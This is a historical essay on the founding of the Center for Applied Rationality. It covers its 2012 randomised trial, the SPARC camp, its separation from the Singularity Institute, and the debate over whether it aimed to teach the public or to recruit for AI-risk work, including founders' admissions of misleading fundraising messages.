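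Both groups filled in surveys before the camps and again about a year later, and asked friends to fill in a survey about them. The researchers also interviewed both groups on intellectual topics and scored the interviews for epistemic rationality. The scoring was unreliable and took a lot of work, so the researchers did not repeat the interviews after the camps, and the trial had no before-and-after test of reasoning. The researchers also followed the other participants who agreed to take part and a comparison group of LessWrong readers, but had not assigned these people at random.

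CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 records that CFAR completed the trial but gives no results. A staff member briefly summarised them in a LessWrong comment. He wrote that income, happiness and exercise "did not visibly trend upward one year later", that there were many other negative results, and that details would follow on CFAR's blog. He called the results "non-negligible evidence of absence".

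With 15 people in one group and 17 in the other, an ordinary statistical test will reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, which is enough to lift an average person above five-sixths of their peers. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and most things worth a few days of somebody's time have modest benefits. But the institute had advertised these camps with talk of superpowers and of the most powerful change a participant had ever made. If gains like that had been typical, and had reached people's income or happiness, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting them.

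CFAR did not publish the details at the time. Years later, a member of one of its comparison groups complained that the omission made him trust its newer research less. The researcher in charge replied that the team had thought the results uninformative because the study was so small, and that not writing them up had been a mistake.

### SPARC and the separation

The first Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free camp for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability, ran from 6 to 13 August 2012 at the University of California, Berkeley. Several of the institute's staff developed it with Paul Christiano, then one of its research associates, and a few others. The institute had planned a similar project in its strategic plan the year before, a two-week summer programme for mathematics and computing olympiad students that it would run if its annual fundraising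 grew by $500,000. The institute called SPARC a step towards the new organisation and towards finding young mathematicians for its own research. CFAR describes the 2013 camp as the first SPARC in its tax return, presumably because it was the first CFAR held as an independent body.

In July 2012 the institute still expected CFAR to separate "later this year". The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described CFAR as "now-separate" and about to hold its own fundraiser. Singularity University, an unrelated organisation, had meanwhile acquired the Summit, so the institute had given up both the camps and the Summit, the two activities that readers had asked about in 2011. It planned to spend much more of its money on research.

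Until then the corporation had little beyond a name and a bank account. Civic Intelligence's *Center for Applied Rationality* reproduces CFAR's first tax return, for 2012. CFAR began that year with $250, took in $70,493 in donations and $20,000 in fees, and spent only $3,219. By the organisers' own figures, staff time for three minicamps cost at least $45,000, so the institute must have paid for most of the work. None of the four founders was an officer. William Ryan was president, Michael Keenan was treasurer, and Divia Melwani, who had taught at the 2011 minicamp, was secretary. All three were unpaid and reported working no hours.

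This explains why CFAR's founding date varies. On its *Official Records* page, CFAR gives 2012, the year it got its name, curriculum and independence. In its 2013 tax return, it gives 2011 as the year of formation, which is correct for the corporation. Critch writes that he co-founded it "between 2011 and 2012".

The new organisation kept ties with the old one. Jesse Liptrap, a bioinformatician and one of the institute's leading donors, was the institute's treasurer in July 2012 and CFAR's treasurer by 2013.

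## Was CFAR founded to teach rationality or to build capacity for AI-risk work?

CFAR's founders had different aims for it. Some hoped to improve the reasoning of the wider public, and some wanted to train a small number of people who were likely to do a lot of good. Anna Salamon, who led the curriculum work, also wanted more people to take AI risk seriously and work on it. One organisation can have all of these aims, but they call for different students. A course for the public has to be cheap enough for a school and simple enough for an ordinary teacher, but these requirements matter little for a course meant to find a few dozen mathematicians.

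### Teaching the public

In the earliest LessWrong post about the new organisation, the Singularity Institute said it wanted material for local meetups, high schools, colleges and seminars, as well as an annual conference and sessions in different cities.

Salamon has since confirmed that this was a real ambition. In comments on her 2022 essay about why CFAR had not got further, she recalled that she and her colleagues had hoped to make millions of people more rational, or at least hundreds of thousands, through clubs and schools. They imagined approaching the kind of donor who gives to art museums and offering to help with legislation the donor cared about by teaching citizens to think better.

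The unit on sunk costs came out of this plan. Yudkowsky was trying to write it so that a meetup group could learn the skill even if the person reading it aloud knew little about rationality. This would explain why the team worked so hard on its booklets, since a skilled instructor could have managed with rougher ones.

By the time of the first 2012 minicamp, according to Salamon, the plan had mostly changed to teaching people who were unusually easy to teach because they cared about the subject and were willing to pay and practise. She knew how to run a good minicamp but had few good ideas for reaching the public. She also liked taking money from the students, so that CFAR would answer to them and not to a donor with a political agenda. She admitted this was ironic, because donors worried about AI risk later paid for much of the work.

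CFAR did not make the change clear to its supporters. It wrote on an early version of its website that it was building a community of "tens of thousands" of students, entrepreneurs, researchers and others. Salamon later conceded that this was more people than were attending workshops. CFAR counted about 1,900 guests at all its programmes of four and a half days or longer, including some people more than once. The price also kept numbers down. CFAR gives its fee as $3,900 from 2012 to 2020, though it must have begun charging this after the three minicamps, which were much cheaper.

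### People likely to do good

The best-known early statement of CFAR's aims is a description of the community it wanted to create, which LessWrong commenters have quoted as its founding principles. Salamon wrote it for *Why CFAR?*, the fundraising post of 28 December 2013, so it is a year and a half younger than CFAR's name. The community was to have three properties:

- **Competence:** the ability to get things done, for example to work hard, follow through on plans, push past fears and run a business.
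- **Epistemic rationality:** the ability to form fairly accurate beliefs, especially where data is limited, wishful thinking is tempting or the conventional wisdom is wrong.
- **Do-gooding:** a desire to make the world better for everyone, a habit of starting or helping with useful projects, and an eye for those that might help a lot.

This fits a plan to train a small number of altruists much better than a plan to teach the public. It doesn't mention AI, but AI-risk work could easily fit, since someone who worried about AI risk in 2013 would have said that the data was limited, the conventional wisdom was wrong and the project might help a lot.

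One reader asked what CFAR was doing to encourage do-gooding, because its work seemed to be mostly about the other two. Another replied that people who wanted to do good could get help with the workshop fee, and that other participants then spent several days with them. Some had come away with ideas they were now working on together. So CFAR seems to have encouraged do-gooding mainly through its choice of participants.

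The early website is harder to classify. CFAR wrote that it taught "adults and exceptional youth", and that a donation would help young aspiring rationalists make good decisions for the future of society as well as for themselves. One commenter thought this obviously meant raising the sanity waterline of the whole population, while another thought it obviously meant training a few people who would then benefit everyone else. The second reading fits the camps CFAR ran, but a donor could reasonably have believed the first.

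### Salamon and AI risk

*The Happiness Code*, Jennifer Kahn's 2016 profile of CFAR for the *New York Times Magazine*, traced the organisation to a problem at the institute, where Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this. She told Kahn that such risks are hard to assess because there is so little data, which also discourages researchers from looking into them. People also tend to avoid thinking about anything vague or depressing. Kahn described CFAR's "original mandate", which Salamon called "staring at the problem of staring at the problem", as helping researchers get past assumptions they did not know they were making.

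In comments on her 2022 essay, Salamon wrote that the 2012 minicamps were still legally part of the institute and included "a class or two on AI safety". CFAR then more or less dropped the subject from its official programme, but AI risk remained a substantial part of her own motivation. It influenced her efforts to keep control of the organisation, the subjects she wanted in the curriculum, and her choice of whom to admit. She wanted to include Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should change a belief, because she thought it would help people follow the argument about AI risk.

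The minicamps' titles are a poor guide to how much they covered AI. The 2011 camp had existential risk in its title but seems to have spent little time on it. The 2012 camps, which Salamon advertised as "Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness" and the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists under that title, did teach AI safety, but only as a small part of the programme. If each class lasted 90 minutes, the length the institute wanted for a unit, AI safety took up between an hour and a half and three hours of a camp that ran for three or eight days.

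Her influence over admissions was also limited at first. In summer 2012 the organisers filled some places at random for their trial, so they had less freedom to pick likely AI researchers. They could still decide which applicants entered the draw, and they chose other participants in the usual way.

One reader doubted that Bayes had anything to do with taking AI risk seriously. A short story about postage stamps had convinced him instantly about fifteen years earlier, before he knew anything about Bayesian reasoning. He wrote that the argument wasn't complicated, yet some very clever people couldn't take it seriously even though they couldn't say what was wrong with it. He suggested finding people who already thought this way instead of trying to create them. This is a good objection to the class on Bayes, but it supports what Salamon told Kahn, that people had trouble looking at the problem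 at all. The reader had reacted the same way to overpopulation and Malthus, among other things. The mass famines that many people predicted from overpopulation in the 1960s did not happen, so people who quickly accept alarming arguments aren't necessarily good at judging them.

Salamon described her motive differently in CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post. When she joined the field in 2008, perhaps twenty people were doing the equivalent of five full-time jobs on AI risk, and she felt isolated from almost everyone else. She took up CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion, hoping to build a community in which people working on the problem would feel less cut off from those around them. Her account is about supporting people who already saw the danger rather than getting more people to see it, as in Kahn's version. Both accounts connect CFAR's founding to AI risk, and neither involves teaching the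 public.

In the same post she admitted that the participants she found most worth her attention were mostly those who might do good work on AI safety, along with those who might donate, organise other alumni or spread the group's culture. She also wrote that a large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in other ways. She gave no separate figure for 2012.

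All this testimony dates from long after the events. In 2025 Salamon was also introducing a reformed CFAR, which gave her some reason to stress the faults of the old one. But the older evidence supports her main point, including her advice to a would-be helper in 2009 and the institute's hope in 2012 that SPARC would find young mathematicians for it.

In December 2016, CFAR announced a "new focus" on AI safety and said it would try to improve thinking among the fairly small groups of people working on existential risk. It promised to discuss later how much of a change this was. Calling the focus new suggests that AI risk had not been the agreed purpose from the start, but the promise of further discussion suggests that the focus was not completely new either. Kahn's article had appeared eleven months earlier, so Salamon did not invent the AI motive to justify the announcement.

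### The other founders

Salamon thinks that Galef and some of the others did not share her motive, and she guesses that Galef cared more about raising the sanity waterline. What the other founders have written mostly fits this, but they wrote much of it to promote CFAR, and a promotional page that omits AI is weak evidence of their motives.

Galef described CFAR's mission in *Projects*, a page on her website from about 2015, as developing and testing strategies for reasoning and decision-making and training people in them. She wrote that it looked for people "motivated to improve the world", and listed researchers, teachers, philanthropists and social entrepreneurs. This is much closer to the altruistic aim of *Why CFAR?* than to a course for everyone. She didn't mention AI as an aim, although she quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who credited CFAR with helping to bring about the Future of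 Life Institute, which he co-founded to study global catastrophic risk.

Galef's later work was broader. 80,000 Hours' *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong* (2017) introduces her as believing that better ways of resolving disagreements, predicting the future and making decisions together could dramatically improve the world. While at CFAR she began *The Scout Mindset*, a popular book that Salamon counts among CFAR's few real attempts to reach the public. When CFAR announced its AI focus in 2016, Galef was starting a small project to help people resolve disagreements. In a comment from the time, quoted in the *Timeline*, Salamon wrote that the project "will not have opinions on AI".

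In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, Andrew Critch asked whether people could do more for the world by learning about biases that interfere with altruistic decisions, such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much when a problem affects a thousand people as when it affects a million. He also asked whether cooperative games could make groups better at assessing arguments. He called rationality an important tool for effective altruism, the attempt to find out how to do the most good and then do it. His example was the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he did not mention AI.

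Michael Smith told Kahn, "We're trying to invent parkour for the mind." In the classes she attended, he taught people to find the hidden motives behind their goals and to stop avoiding bad news. His example was a man with a suspicious mole who refuses to see a doctor, though the lessons could also help somebody face the risk from AI.

Other accounts are just as general. Wallace (2021) wrote in *58 minutes with … Julia Galef* that all four founders wanted to bring the principles of the rationalist movement into everyday life. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who took part in the discussions before CFAR's founding, recalled that they were about whether to create an organisation to teach rationality. An intensive care nurse who attended the first weekend workshop in 2012 recalled in Vox's *Julia Galef thinks we should be more like scouts instead of soldiers* (2022) that Galef taught probability to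 a room full of philosophy students and programmers. An AI-risk charity would want such students, but they were also the people reading LessWrong in 2012, so their presence doesn't show why CFAR was founded.

### Did CFAR mislead its supporters?

Several readers objected when Salamon wrote in the comments on her essay that CFAR had never focused on the population at large. One predicted that a large share of the people who knew about CFAR, possibly most, would have said it was trying to raise the sanity waterline. A sixteen-year-old reader had written in 2013 that its methods could do this "on a global scale", and in 2015 a donor had given $100 with the words "Let's raise that sanity waterline!" The critic argued that if raising the waterline was not the goal, CFAR's public statements were deceptive, probably deliberately.

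Salamon accepted much of this. She called the statements deceptive in a way that was common "but nevertheless bad". The founders had conflicting hopes for CFAR, and they avoided contradicting anyone who thought it would fulfil all of them. When they wrote fundraising posts, they asked what would sound good and be true, but they should have asked what they were prepared to commit to. People liked CFAR and gave it money when it sounded as if it would do everything.

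She defended the teaching itself, writing that many of the staff sincerely wanted to improve participants' thinking and had taught a good number of them useful skills. She thought it basically true that CFAR had tried to raise the sanity waterline of clever hobbyists who were willing to pay and practise. But she said that she and some others had also tried to steer participants towards work they thought would help the world, and that she had not realised at the time how this could conflict with making people saner.

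Some former staff thought she had conceded too much. One had tried unusually hard to avoid such dishonesty when speaking for CFAR, and doubted that her description fit most of its other communications, including nearly all of her own. Another, who worked there from 2017 to 2021, said the staff had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on a purpose, and that several of them really had been aiming to raise the general level of rationality.

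The charge is weakest for the 2012 minicamps. The Singularity Institute advertised them under its own name, so applicants could see that an organisation concerned with AI was running them. CFAR became easier to misunderstand once it had its own name and no official AI classes. In reply to the 2016 announcement, one participant wrote that he had been willing to attend a workshop partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". He was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI and found the subject embarrassing among his friends. People like him might have stayed away if CFAR had advertised Salamon's motive, so the separation brought in students the institute could not easily have attracted itself.

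Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019, made a related charge when it announced new workshops in September 2025. He wrote that some staff had had agendas, often unstated, which they could put ahead of participants' interests. Salamon disputed this and said that when she hoped to recruit a participant for AI safety, she had generally told them so. Another reader commented that disclosing a conflict of interest usually does not make people less biased. Sabien did not work at CFAR in 2012, so his charge is not evidence about its founding.

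### Did AI risk help CFAR find out what worked?

Salamon had hoped that caring about AI risk would keep the teaching honest. Yudkowsky had argued that people develop rationality best when they need it for something else they care about, and that anyone who teaches it should also be doing serious work in another field. AI risk looked like a suitable test of the techniques. In her 2022 essay, Salamon concluded that it had mostly failed, because it took far too long to find out whether a technique had helped to make AI safer. She could see much sooner whether participants were impressed, trusted MIRI or were thinking about a career in AI safety. She wrote that these signals had influenced which techniques she taught, even while she was telling herself not to persuade anyone of anything.

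Her main example is "internal double crux", a technique in which a participant holds a conversation between what they believe in the abstract and what they actually expect to happen, until the two agree. Salamon gave it a prominent place in workshops for computer scientists and for MIRI's summer fellows, largely because it often led people to take AI risk seriously. She later came to think people often used it to talk themselves into things they already had a motive to believe. One man who had burnt out working on AI safety went through the exercise with her, happily returned to the work, and burnt out again about a year later. But MIRI's summer programme began in 2015 and the workshops for computer scientists in 2018, so this example is not direct evidence about the early camps.

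The slow feedback in AI-risk work explains much less about 2011 and 2012. The instructors were teaching people to estimate quantities, update on other people's guesses and recognise sunk costs, and they could have tested these skills within days or weeks. The randomised trial did not depend on AI either.

Her point about quick social rewards fits the early camps better. She wrote that CFAR kept or dropped lessons based on how convincing the staff found them, how much students liked them and how students seemed to change. In 2011 the institute was already judging the minicamp largely by whether people were glad they came. But there is no sign that the organisers chose exercises in 2011 or 2012 because those exercises won people over to the institute.

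Several readers thought rationality and AI safety should never have been combined. One compared a camp for both to a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen. Salamon disagreed, saying that work on basic questions about what intelligence is sometimes gives quick feedback and had improved the curriculum. Another reader argued that AI safety is a bad subject for learning to reason when the instructors believe they already know the right answer. The objection applies even to the class or two on AI safety at the 2012 minicamps. An instructor who thinks the danger is real will find it hard to tell whether an unconvinced student has reasoned badly or found a flaw in the argument, and unlike with the trivia cards, there is no answer to look up afterwards.
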